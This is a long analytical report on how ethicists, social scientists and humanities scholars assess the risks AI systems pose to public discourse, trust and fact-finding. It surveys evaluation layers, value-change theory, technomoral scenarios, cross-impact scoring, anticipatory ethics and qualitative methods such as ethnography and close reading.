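# How the humanities and social sciences assess the risks that AI systems pose to public discourse, trust and fact-finding

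## What value risks are and why technical tests miss them

A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. On many platforms, it estimates the chance that the user will click, reply to or share each candidate post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. Suppose a platform's predictions are excellent and insults attract replies. An insult with an 8% chance of a reply then outranks a patient argument with a 5% chance. People who post notice what gets read, so some sharpen their tone and others stop posting. A year later, the platform's users argue about politics more bitterly. The platform has broken no law and none of its own rules, and an engineer who compares the predictions with what users did will conclude that the system works.

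The case is imaginary, and researchers would need experiments to find out how closely real feeds resemble it. It illustrates a *value risk*, the chance that a system weakens or distorts something a society values, even if no one can identify a person it has injured. Ethicists, social scientists and humanities scholars have developed ways to look for such damage because the usual tests of AI systems were not designed to find it.

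A formal argument explains why accurate prediction offers no protection. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, reconstruct it from work by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Someone cares about several features of the world, but the system optimizes a proxy that contains only some of them. Under mild assumptions, pushing the proxy ever higher eventually leaves that person arbitrarily badly off, judged by everything they care about, because the system improves the features in the proxy by sacrificing the others. In the feed, the proxy includes clicks but not civility. The argument also applies when different people care about different features. Those whose concerns the designers left out end up worse off than before, rather than merely missing the benefits. Participants at the workshop pointed out that the argument assumes the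 features are independent. If civil posts also drew clicks, chasing clicks would partly protect civility. The argument therefore shows that a well-functioning feed can do this kind of damage, but leaves open whether any particular feed does.

### Change, corruption and the need for a standard

The damage in the example comes from a *sociotechnical system*, not from the software itself. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, institutions and incentives that shape its effects. For a feed, these include the people who post, the advertisers who pay for attention and the journalists who quote what trends. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of two crashes of self-driving test vehicles. US investigators found appropriate technical safety measures in both vehicles,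 but the human operators had rarely used them, or had used them hesitantly.

*Value change* is a shift in which values people hold, how they rank them or what they think those values require. It may be for the better, and philosophers have several theories of how it happens. *Value corruption* is value change, or loss of the conditions a value depends on, that an assessor judges to be for the worse. The assessor has to state the standard for that judgement by saying which value is at issue, whose it is and what would count as damage to it.

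A rise in angry posts is a loss by a standard of civility, but it may be an improvement by a standard of equal voice if the posts come from people who used to stay silent about how officials treated them. A bare finding that "discourse got worse" hides the choice between these standards.

Replacing the word "worse" with a number does not remove the choice. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) trace the value judgements through the whole evaluation process. Evaluators decide which harm deserves measuring, pick a metric to stand for it and set a threshold for "safe enough". The same rate of factual error may be tolerable in a tool for creative writing and unacceptable in one that people use to read the news. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argue that legitimate thresholds need to come from suitable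 institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or fair deliberation that includes the people affected.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, proposes that evaluators describe whose values a system expresses without judging them. Johnson compared an early Google language model's answers with the distribution of answers to the World Values Survey in different countries. The model's answers about whether one would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. This is useful evidence of whose values the model expresses, but somebody still has to defend a view of what its answers should be like before anyone can decide whether closeness to a particular country is damage.

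### Public discourse, trust and fact-finding

*Public discourse*, or civic discourse, is the exchange through which people inform themselves, argue and form political opinions, during elections and between them. It needs places where people can speak, a reasonable chance of being heard, some contact with opponents' reasons, and enough restraint that people answer the argument rather than attack the speaker. A ranking system can weaken that restraint, as in the opening case. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, can also overwhelm the places where people speak. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found magazines whose editors had closed their online submission portals because they received so much poor machine-written work. Writers lost an outlet even though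 nobody had censored them. If a system were damaging discourse, researchers could expect to see more hostile posts in people's feeds, a narrower range of people posting, and colder ratings of political opponents in surveys, a measure known as affective polarization. An election or a war could produce the same changes, so they are weak evidence of harm from the system without a comparison group.

Polls measure how much people trust the news, scientists or a chatbot, but not whether that trust is deserved. Commentators still treat a fall in trust as bad news. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to this habit in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. She distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which means that the person or institution they trust is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. She argues that the aim should be well-placed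 trust, since anyone who trusts a liar would be better off trusting less. To place trust well, people need evidence they can use to judge who deserves it.

A system can therefore do damage by winning trust it has not earned or by making people doubt reliable sources. It can also make evidence less reliable. A familiar voice on the telephone used to be a fair sign of who was calling, but Li and colleagues record several companies that lost money to deepfakes (synthetic video or audio imitating a real person) of their executives. Researchers should check whether people's trust follows accuracy. If users rely on a chatbot as much when it is wrong as when it is right, their trust is badly placed, whatever its level.

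*Fact-finding* is how a society establishes what is true, through practices such as journalism, research, courts and fact-checking. It depends on people who check before they publish, records that others can consult, and the correction of errors. Convincing falsehoods that are easy to produce strain all three. Weidinger and colleagues cite an AI-generated image, widely shared on Twitter, that led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon and briefly moved the US stock market. Damage could also happen more slowly, if reporters or lawyers lose the skill of checking because a machine usually does it for them. Signs of damage would include invented citations in court filings, longer delays before corrections appear, and professionals who perform worse once the tool is taken away.

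The court cases in Li and colleagues' collection show how such damage arises. A system presented false statements as facts, a fault known as hallucination, and a user submitted them to a court without checking them. Li and colleagues judge that the damage required both failures. A test of the model alone would have caught the hallucination but not the user's failure to check.

### Three layers of evaluation

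Most technical testing of generative AI consists of prompting a model and scoring its answers. In a 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues placed this work at the *capability* layer and proposed two further layers around it. At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study what happens to people who use a system or encounter its output. At the *systemic impact* layer, they study the effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

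The paper uses misinformation as its example. A capability test can measure how often a chatbot produces false statements. But whether people believe them depends on who is reading, why they are reading, and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content, so measuring belief requires human participants. The effect of false beliefs on public knowledge also depends on how people share information and whether institutions can supply authoritative facts, and laboratory studies of individual users include neither.

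The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a plant or process by assessing each component separately and adding up the results. That suited hazardous materials in confined settings, but it fails where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause accidents even when every part does its job. Weidinger and colleagues add that some harms are too small to detect in any one user and become visible only across a population, which is the form most damage to public discourse would take.

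The scheme divides the opening case into three separate investigations. A computer scientist checks how well the feed predicts clicks. A psychologist tests whether reading the feed makes people dislike their opponents more. A political scientist asks whether argument across the platform, or the country, has changed since the feed was introduced. All three can start on the same day, because the layers don't have to be studied in order.

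The disciplines divide broadly along these layers. Computer science supplies most capability testing. Psychologists, ethnographers and researchers in human–computer interaction work on the second layer, while sociologists, economists, political scientists and communication scholars have the methods for the third. Philosophers, historians and literary scholars fit none of the layers neatly, because much of their work concerns what is being measured. For example, someone has to decide whether sarcasm counts as hostility before anyone can count hostile posts. *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) recommends that computing practitioners seek that conceptual clarity from humanists and social scientists at the start of a project, and warns that attempts to add ethical structures to a finished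 technology rarely succeed.

### What evaluators have done with the scheme

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023 and found few evaluations at the two outer layers, a shortage they called the context gap. Researchers have often used the scheme since then, though more often to classify risks than to measure them.

Li and colleagues used it to sort the failures behind their incidents. They counted 118 failures in development and testing, mostly at the capability layer, and 301 in how people used the systems, mostly at the human interaction layer. Deliberate misuse accounted for 198. The figures suggest that capability testing addresses the smaller share of failures, but they are of little use for assessing value risks, because the databases define an incident as a single event and one of them requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking would rarely be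 recorded because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

Researchers can try to get round this by imagining harms in advance. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, extended the three layers to AI agents at work and had a language model generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. Erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3% of the scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The scenarios are a good source of hypotheses about, say, newsrooms. That percentage, however, describes what one model wrote when prompted to consider each layer, so it can't show how often skills actually fade.

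Developers' own reports contain little evaluation of their models' social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, since outside studies were included because they evaluated something, whereas developers' reports counted even if they evaluated nothing, but this doesn't change the developers' low score. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations tend to run only if they help the product or the business, or "if regulation forces us". The seven topics graded, such as bias, privacy and energy use, were also the easier ones to assess. Reuel and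 colleagues excluded effects on trust and other society-level impacts because these depend on how people deploy a model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closer to measuring interaction. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. Testers ran fixed prompts, tried to break the safeguards, and used the applications as ordinary people might, to plan a meal or a trip or to read about a television series without spoilers. After this ordinary use, the testers rated statements such as "I trust the application" and annotators judged the conversations separately, which comes close to putting O'Neill's distinction into a questionnaire.

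The two groups did not always agree. In the example scores that NIST (2025) published, where 10 is the highest risk, users put a meal planner at 2.03 and annotators put it at 3.56. For a television application, users gave the higher score, 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58. The groups answered different questions, and these scores did not include the trust item, so the gaps show only that perception and expert judgement can differ. These examples concern meal planning and television spoilers, but the method could also be applied to news and politics. In September 2026 NIST issued a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

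The systemic layer of assessment is still the least developed. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to assess how vulnerable or resilient a society is. This makes sense if the same chatbot does more harm where there are few fact-checkers. But *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) finds that assessors almost everywhere still examine model outputs and that there is little infrastructure for observing systems in use. Good capability scores cannot replace such observation, because models with comparable scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for their users, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026).

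### "High-risk" in two senses

In general use, high-risk AI is AI whose failure or misuse could do serious harm. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category defined by product type and area of use. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that the Act ties obligations to a system's intended purpose and context. The category includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A feed that ranks posts for engagement has no such purpose, and it does not enter the category just because millions of people argue about politics on it. The feed could still do serious harm, so the lack of a legal label is not evidence that a system leaves public discourse unharmed.

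### Which evidence answers which question

Because no single method covers all three layers, assessors combine several. Philosophers analyse concepts and write scenarios to work out which values a system could alter before many people use it. Ethnographers and close readers find out what a value means in a particular newsroom or community, and public consultation brings in the people whose standard is at stake. Researchers run experiments on social media users to learn whether a feed's ranking changes attitudes or behaviour, and persuasion experiments test whether conversations with chatbots do. Auditors record what a working system shows or answers, and survey researchers ask how many people rely on it and how far they believe it. Review panels must then use such findings to judge whether a project is acceptable. The risk reports required by European law show which dangers companies looked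 for and what they say they did about them.

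## Anticipating value change through concepts and scenarios

Before a company releases an AI system, philosophers assessing it have no users to survey or answers to audit. They instead distinguish between kinds of value change, study the history of earlier technologies, and reason about how people will probably argue over the new one. The results are possibilities rather than findings, but assessors can use them to decide what to measure later, and designers can use them to decide what to revise while the design is still easy to change.

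### Five types of value change

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a typology of value change in *Design for value change* (2018). He addressed it to practitioners of value-sensitive design, who try to build moral values into a technology while they design it, and who had paid little attention to how values change once people use it. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a paper that van de Poel co-wrote, give examples of five types:

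- *A new value emerges.* Sustainability became a value in its own right only in the twentieth century, as environmental problems grew.
- *An existing value becomes relevant to a technology.* Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability. Studies then found that the noise disturbed neighbours and could harm their mental health, so health became something to design for too.
- *Priorities shift.* Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and only gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
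- *The meaning of a value changes.* People once understood privacy largely as having a room of one's own. Now they mostly mean control over information.
- *The requirements change.* When the EU outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house hens differently, although animal welfare may have meant the same as before and mattered no more.

An assessor who ignores these differences can miss a change. A survey that asks how important privacy is would detect a shift in priority, but respondents could give the same score ten years apart while meaning different things by privacy. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, made people at the wearer's table uneasy even when it was not recording. A designer who thought of privacy only as data protection would have missed this problem.

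Social media are an example of an existing value becoming relevant. At first, many people wanted platforms left largely unregulated to protect free speech. Van der Weij and colleagues write that after fake news and political polarization spread there, truth and the prevention of harm also began to guide decisions about which messages to allow. They also suggest that a negative emotional climate on social media could make people care more about security and therefore prefer policies that favour conformity and stability. That would be a shift in priorities, and researchers can test this hypothesis.

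Identifying the type of value change does not settle whether it is for the worse. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes explaining a change from judging it. Someone who fully understands why a value changed can still welcome the change, reject it or think it morally neutral. They may also be uncertain, because a new technology may create situations nobody has experienced, and moral judgement partly depends on experience. He describes value corruption as moral regress.

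### How technologies unsettle moral habits

To anticipate value change, an assessor needs some idea of how technology causes it. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, starts by distinguishing hard impacts from soft ones. Hard impacts, such as a reactor explosion, are quantifiable, widely recognised as harmful and traceable to a cause. Soft impacts are changes in relationships, norms and aspirations, and they include most damage to public discourse or trust.

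Swierstra argues that people follow most moral rules without thinking about them until something makes a rule problematic. Technology can do this by revealing consequences. Offering a guest a cigarette, for example, was good manners until X-rays and computer statistics showed the harm smoking did. Technology can also make the people affected more visible, as television did with the victims of distant famines, or less visible. Finally, it can create options that turn into duties. Swierstra describes this as "can" sometimes implying "ought", the reverse of the principle philosophers often cite. Nobody blames a non-swimmer for failing to rescue a drowning person, but someone who has learned to swim may have a duty to try.

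Swierstra's main case is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Religious authorities warned that the pill would loosen sexual morality. They were right that morality would change, but Swierstra expects that most of his readers would not call the change corruption.

The pill was only one cause of the change. Van de Poel points out that personal values had begun to shift before its introduction, while the public norm stayed conservative. Family doctors, who had avoided prescribing unreliable contraceptives for fear of contributing to abortions, now had a reason to prescribe. Women could also take the pill for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo, and by 1976 some 40% of Dutch women used it. An assessor who studied only the pill's chemistry in 1960 would have missed these social factors. Van de Poel concludes that there are no general laws of value change, only mechanisms that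 recur in some cases and may be absent in others.

### Writing a technomoral scenario

A technomoral scenario is a story about how a technology and people's morals could change each other. Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding developed the method in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (2010) and tried it out on biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on human beings. According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the method was meant to correct three faults in ordinary scenarios. Ordinary scenarios usually rely on technologists, who treat moral questions haphazardly. These scenarios also portray societies in which nobody disagrees, and they treat moral beliefs as independent of the technology, so that people in 2050 judge new machines by today's standards.

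The method has three steps, illustrated here with a scenario invented for this report in which most people come to look up facts through chatbots.

The assessor first describes the present moral landscape, meaning who owes what to whom in matters of fact. Newspapers name their sources and print corrections. Teachers expect pupils to say where a claim comes from. Private readers have lighter duties, and someone who repeats a false report can usually blame the newspaper that printed it. All these rules depend on an author who can answer for a mistake. The assessor also notes existing disagreements, such as how much readers should check, because a new technology often upsets a balance that was already unstable.

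Next, the assessor anticipates the controversies that could arise because a chatbot blends many sources into one answer, which makes the rule about answerable authors harder to apply. To do this, the assessor works through the stock arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) describes these arguments as the "grammar" of such debates. Some are about consequences. Supporters will say that people who could never afford expert advice now get usable answers, and critics will reply that one error can reach millions of people. Others are about rights and duties. A person whom a chatbot has slandered will demand a correction, and somebody will have to decide who must issue it. Publishers will want payment for the reporting behind the answers.

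Other arguments concern the good life. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make memory superfluous. Critics are likely to say that chatbots will do the same to the ability to find things out, and others will reply that people got used to writing. Going through the whole list of arguments helps because assessors might otherwise consider only the side they sympathize with.

Finally, the assessor writes more than one scenario for how the controversies could close. In one, companies might take on the duties of a newspaper, so that chatbots name a source for each claim and send corrections to everyone who received a wrong answer. Checking a claim would then take one click, and people might start to see it as a duty and blame anyone who repeats a falsehood without checking. In van de Poel's terms, fact-finding would still be a value, but the requirements attached to it would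 have changed.

AI answers might also be right so often that people stop checking them and accept "the chatbot told me" as a complete excuse for being wrong. Checking would become a job for specialists. This would be corruption if citizens should be able to catch the errors of those who inform them, but it could be progress if the aim is for as many people as possible to hold true beliefs. Courts, schools and newsrooms might also keep the old rules while everyone else relaxes them.

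Moral disputes over a technology seldom stay settled. Swierstra's example is organ transplantation, which at first conflicted with the rule that surgeons may not take vital organs from the living. The new concept of brain death got around that rule. A drug that suppresses immune reactions then made transplants routine, patients came to regard them as a right, and a shortage of organs started a dispute that has gone on in the Netherlands since the 1970s. A careful scenario about chatbots would likewise consider what happens after a dispute is settled. If chatbots name their sources, for example, businesses and governments have a reason to publish pages for them to cite.

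Anyone can invent an ending to a scenario, so the method needs a way to decide which endings to consider. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, would admit only realistic possibilities. These need positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent, and it is not enough that current knowledge fails to rule them out. The ending in which people stop checking has a plausible mechanism, because people have little reason to verify a source that has rarely misled them. The ending in which companies accept a newspaper's duties is weaker until the assessor can say what would make them do so.

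Hopster also advises assessors who want to guide decisions to focus on realistic scenarios that would do serious harm. The analogy is with climate science, where it is hard to estimate how likely each scenario is. This focus makes sense for choosing precautions, but readers who see only the worst scenarios will get a distorted picture of what is likely.

Swierstra and Hopster both present their work as anticipation rather than prediction. By that standard, a scenario has not failed if it does not come true, but this also means that a collection of scenarios cannot be judged by how many came true. Van der Weij and colleagues accept that some value change cannot be foreseen, and they recommend small trials, monitoring throughout a product's life, and designs that people can alter later.

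### Scoring how developments affect one another

A written scenario can follow only a few developments at once. Ten developments that could each go two or three ways produce thousands of combinations, and writers tend to pick those that resemble the past or that they would like to see. In *Exploring value change*, De Wildt and Schweizer (2022) use a method called cross-impact balances to search all the combinations.

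The assessor lists the developments and the states each could take, then gets scores from experts or the research literature for how strongly each state directly promotes or restrains every state of the other developments, usually from +3 (strongly promotes) to −3 (strongly restrains). A computer checks every combination of states and keeps those in which each development is in the state that the scores from all the others favour on balance.

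The table shows a made-up example with three developments, each with two states. A positive score pushes towards the state at the head of the column, and a negative score pushes equally hard towards its opposite.

| If this is the case | Chatbots show source links | Errors often come to light | People value checking highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots show source links | – | −1 | +2 |
| Chatbots hide source links | – | +1 | −2 |
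| Errors often come to light | +1 | – | +2 |
| Errors seldom come to light | 0 | – | −1 |
| People value checking highly | +2 | +2 | – |
| People value checking little | −2 | −2 | – |

In one combination, chatbots show links, errors often come to light and people value checking. The links column totals +3 (+1 from errors and +2 from checking), so companies have reason to keep showing links. The errors column totals −1 + 2 = +1 and the checking column +2 + 2 = +4. Every total supports the existing state, so the combination is stable. The opposite combination is also stable, with totals of −2, −1 and −3. The other six are unstable. For example, if chatbots show links but errors seldom come to light and people care little about checking, the links column totals −2, and companies would drop the links.

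In this example, a society that checks chatbots' answers and one that does not are both stable, but errors come to light much more often in the one that checks. Counting scandals is therefore an unreliable way to monitor chatbots, because a year with few scandals could mean that few people are checking.

The example also shows how much can depend on one guess. Suppose a law forces chatbots to show links. With the scores above, the society that values checking little is no longer stable, because the links (+2) outweigh the lack of scandals (−1). But if links don't make people value checking more, the +2 should be 0, and that society remains stable under the law. An experiment could measure this effect, and the assessor can see from the matrix that it is worth measuring.

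De Wildt and Schweizer studied voice assistants such as Alexa, asking whether owners would come to feel obliged to tell visitors that a device was listening. Drawing on one expert and the research literature, they scored ten developments. Of 5,184 combinations, twelve were consistent, and these formed two groups of six. Privacy and consideration for guests ended up with low importance where governments enforced privacy rules, but became important where enforcement was weak.

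De Wildt and Schweizer assume that a value gains importance when it is associated with more problems, so low importance need not mean that the value is in decay. Privacy mattered less in the well-regulated group because it was in less danger.

The method cannot produce a value that nobody put on the list. It also represents society as one average person, so it misses how people disagree and influence each other. De Wildt and Schweizer say the results are at best suggestive as predictions. They think the method is better for explaining how a change could happen and for getting people to discuss their assumptions. That seems right, given that one expert helped to fill in the matrix.

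### Emotions and art as guides to what is at stake

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent*, argue that emotions help people notice which values to consider. Standard risk assessment multiplies the probability of an unwanted outcome by its size and weighs the result against the benefits. An assessor who works this way has already decided which outcomes count, and tends to leave out fairness, autonomy and what makes a life go well.

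Danielsen and Roeser draw on two philosophers to link needs to values and values to emotions. Soran Reader held that important human values grow out of needs, the things without which a person is damaged. Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's flourishing. For example, people need relationships, so they value trust, and they feel differently towards someone who seems trustworthy than towards someone who does not. If this is right, unease about a system is evidence that a value may be at stake, even if the person cannot yet name that value. Danielsen and Roeser infer that AI systems cannot genuinely reason according to human values, because they have no needs of this kind. On that view, the risk scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated with a language model may be useful prompts, but people have to judge what matters in them.

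Art can produce such reactions to a technology that does not exist yet. Danielsen and Roeser discuss *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. In the play, a scientist called Mx writes an encyclopedia entry on the future of vision with the help of a language-learning model. She looks forward to a time when technology forms images directly in the brain, everyone sees the same calculated world and personal viewpoints disappear. When she tries to discuss something with the model, it sometimes just repeats what she said earlier. A listener who finds this eerie learns something about the value of seeing for oneself, which a list of values such as accuracy and access would probably omit.

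Emotions can also be biased, as Danielsen and Roeser stress, and fear of foreigners is one example. They propose "emotional deliberation", in which people examine their emotions critically while using them to think. The evidence for the role of art is thin. It consists of a philosophical argument and their own interpretation of one play, with no study of what audiences took from it. The argument gives good reason to treat emotional reactions as a source of candidates for the list, but it does not show that a value is in danger whenever someone feels that it is.

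### Lazar's defence of anticipatory ethics

Ethicists who look ahead have faced much the same complaints since they wrote about nanotechnology in the 2000s. The philosopher Seth Lazar concedes a good deal before answering them in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Above all, Lazar concedes that the forecasting record is poor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (in 2001) and the activist Eli Pariser (in 2011) warned that personalized media could shut people into echo chambers and "filter bubbles", where they would meet only agreeable views. In its strong form, the thesis was that this would happen because the technology made it possible. Lazar writes that things turned out to be much more complicated, citing Axel Bruns's book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019). He is just as critical of predictions that synthetic content would destroy democratic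 institutions by itself, and of Shoshana Zuboff's picture of people as puppets of targeted advertising, since research has found that such advertising has modest effects at best.

He traces these failures to technological determinism, the belief that one can infer a technology's overall effects from its internal properties. The strong filter-bubble thesis left out what people read, watch and hear outside their feeds. That thesis failed, but feeds may still have weaker effects, which experiments have to measure.

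Lazar proposes looking for hazards and opportunities instead of making overall predictions. These are features of a system that make a bad or good outcome more likely in a given setting. For example, "Answers without sources make errors harder to catch" describes a hazard, while "Chatbots will end shared truth" is an overall prediction that nobody could support. In Lazar's own example, AI agents that act for users will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already hold great power. He says this creates a tendency towards further concentration, but not that power will become more concentrated.

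He also limits how far ahead to look. The *technological horizon* encloses the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and existing institutions, including plausible extensions of current systems. Beyond it, people can only guess at both the machines and the society around them, and there is no existing design to improve.

Lazar's assumption that institutions stay roughly fixed makes the analysis manageable, but it fits poorly with technomoral scenarios, which are meant to show that moral standards change too. The assumption is probably harmless for a product due next year. Over a generation, it would repeat the error of judging 2050 by today's morals.

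According to Lazar, anticipation is most needed when technical progress is fast, research discoveries could quickly come into use across society, possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence the outcome beforehand.

Whether there is time to wait and see depends on how fast AI is deployed, and scholars disagree about that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies take a long time to become products that people use. Lazar answers that AI companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update, and that as early as 2010, research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Both can be right, because schools and courts take years to change how they use a chatbot, but a company can change the model behind it overnight, which leaves assessors no time to wait.

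AI offers more ways to intervene than cloning or medicine, where ethicists can mostly only advise for or against. For example, developers can change how a chatbot presents its sources. Opponents of compulsory review see uncertainty about AI's effects as a reason against it, arguing that nobody can usefully assess unknowable effects.

Critics say that ethicists who take powerful AI seriously feed hype and do the companies' marketing for them, even when their forecasts are grim. Lazar replies that conditional claims, such as "if systems gain this ability, then this hazard arises", cannot plausibly feed hype. This is too quick, because headlines tend to drop the "if". He is more convincing when he says that progress in AI has been real and that accurate descriptions of it will sometimes sound exaggerated. Critics also say that attention to future risks distracts from present harms. Lazar calls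 this an empirical question that reasoning alone cannot settle, which is fair, but the same applies to the hope that the two causes help each other.

### Prevented harm or false alarm

Lazar contrasts the failures with one success. Researchers warned that machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. He says the actual harm has been smaller than readers of their work might have feared, because the researchers demonstrated the bias early, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst systems.

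He gives no figures for the harm or the reduction, and there is at least one terrible counterexample. Danielsen and Roeser describe the Dutch benefits scandal, which began around 2005. The tax authorities used an automated system that put families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds under extra scrutiny. A family that made a tiny mistake on a form could be forced to repay enormous sums. The scandal ruined many families, and numerous children were taken from their parents. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, and in 2025 many families were still waiting for compensation.

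One scandal does not refute Lazar, who never claimed that the warnings prevented every harm, and this one started before most of the research he has in mind. But it went on for years after that research began to appear, and officials did not respond to the people affected. It also suggests another reason the known harm might look modest, since harm done by a public office to people with little influence can take a decade to come to light.

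The larger problem is that anyone whose forecast fails can give the same reply as Lazar. Pariser could say that filter bubbles never formed because his book frightened the platforms into varying their feeds. An assessor would need several kinds of evidence to tell a prevented harm from a false alarm.

One kind of evidence that a warning prevented harm is a demonstration that the uncorrected system causes it. Warnings about bias have strong evidence of this kind. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying gender were much less accurate for some groups than for others. Another kind is a documented link between the warning and a remedy, such as a dated design change or a cancelled purchase for which the decision-makers cited the research. The best evidence would be a comparison between similar organizations that did and did not heed the warning. The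 warning probably helped if the organizations that ignored it did more harm, and it was probably a false alarm if neither group did any. Researchers could also remove the safeguard in a controlled test and see whether the harm returns.

"Less severe than feared" means little unless the forecaster recorded at the time how much harm they feared, by when, and on what assumptions about precautions. Lazar himself remarks that futurists rarely hold themselves accountable for past predictions. The chatbot scenario could be improved by adding, before release, a prediction that if source links stay hidden, the share of users who ever open a source will halve within two years, and that it will fall less on services that display the links.

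## Field studies, close reading and public consultation

Scenario writing depends on what an assessor can imagine, while other qualitative methods start with evidence, such as what people do around a system, the texts it produces, the history of similar technologies and the objections of people it will affect. This evidence is mostly words, so readers who want to judge it need to know how the researcher drew conclusions from it.

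### Watching people work with AI

An ethnographer studying chatbots and fact-checking would spend weeks or months in a newsroom, sitting beside fact-checkers and noting which claims they ask the chatbot about, whether they open the sources it cites, and which steps they skip when a deadline is close. She would write up her field notes the same day. In interviews, she would ask open questions, such as what happened the last time the chatbot was wrong, and later label passages of the transcripts by theme, which is called coding.

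A researcher studying a newsroom checks a claim by comparing what people told her with what she saw them do, since people often describe the official procedure instead of their habits. She also looks for cases that don't fit the claim, asks a colleague to code the same transcripts independently, and may show the participants a draft. However, nobody can repeat her months of fieldwork, and her findings may not apply to other newsrooms.

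Researchers can also study their own use of AI. Oduro and Kneese describe a group at the University of Washington whose members recorded their use of generative AI for several months, along with their reflections, to find out how accessible the tools were. The group found subtle ableism (prejudice against disabled people) in some of the output, which a standard set of prompts could easily have missed. But academics who keep such a diary may notice things that most users would not.

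To study a larger group, researchers can ask people to describe particular occasions when they used AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in knowledge work, such as writing and analysis, and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI on the job. The workers described their effort shifting from producing material to checking it, fitting it into the task and overseeing the result. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

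That matters for fact-finding, because how carefully a worker checks a machine's answer then depends on how much they doubt the machine. The study can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, since people who dislike checking may prefer to trust the tool. It also relies on self-reports, and people who have stopped checking may not notice that they have. An ethnographer could observe people failing to check, but only a survey with a representative sample could show how common this is.

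### Reading what systems produce

Close reading means reading a text slowly and asking what effects its wording, tone, plot and omissions have. The record consists of the text and the critic's commentary. Another critic can check the interpretation by rereading the text, looking for passages that the interpretation fails to explain, and trying a rival reading.

In August 2017 a Facebook user in Myanmar posted a call in Burmese to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, in the country. Facebook's translation feature rendered it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) gives both versions. A test that counted mistranslated sentences would record one error, the same as for a garbled recipe. A reader of Burmese would see that an incitement to murder had become harmless nonsense, and that anyone who relied on the English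 would have no reason to act. (Facebook said that it used a different system to detect hate speech.)

Literary scholars look for such patterns across many texts. In *Experimental Narratives* (2024), Nina Beguš compared 250 stories that people wrote in 2019 with 80 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated in 2023. The people and the models responded to the same prompts, about someone who creates an artificial human or falls in love with one. Versions of the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor loves his own statue, appeared throughout both sets. The models' stories were more progressive about gender and sexuality than the human ones. They occasionally had an inventive twist, but their scenarios and language were less imaginative.

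A benchmark for gender bias would probably have scored the models above the people and measured nothing else. Beguš's reading also points to a possible narrowing in the range of stories, which would matter if many writers began from such drafts. But "less imaginative" is a reader's judgment, and a critic who values clear plots might disagree. The models are also several generations old, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison before applying it to current ones.

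Historians compare a new technology with an older one, using documents to trace how the older one affected people and asking whether the same causes are present now. In an August 2026 interview with University of California Press for *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, Lauren Goodlad, a scholar of Victorian literature, compares the AI boom with the nineteenth century. She points to the pseudo-scientific ranking of intelligence, the exploitation of factory labour, and the monopolies in railways, oil and steel that legislators eventually curbed.

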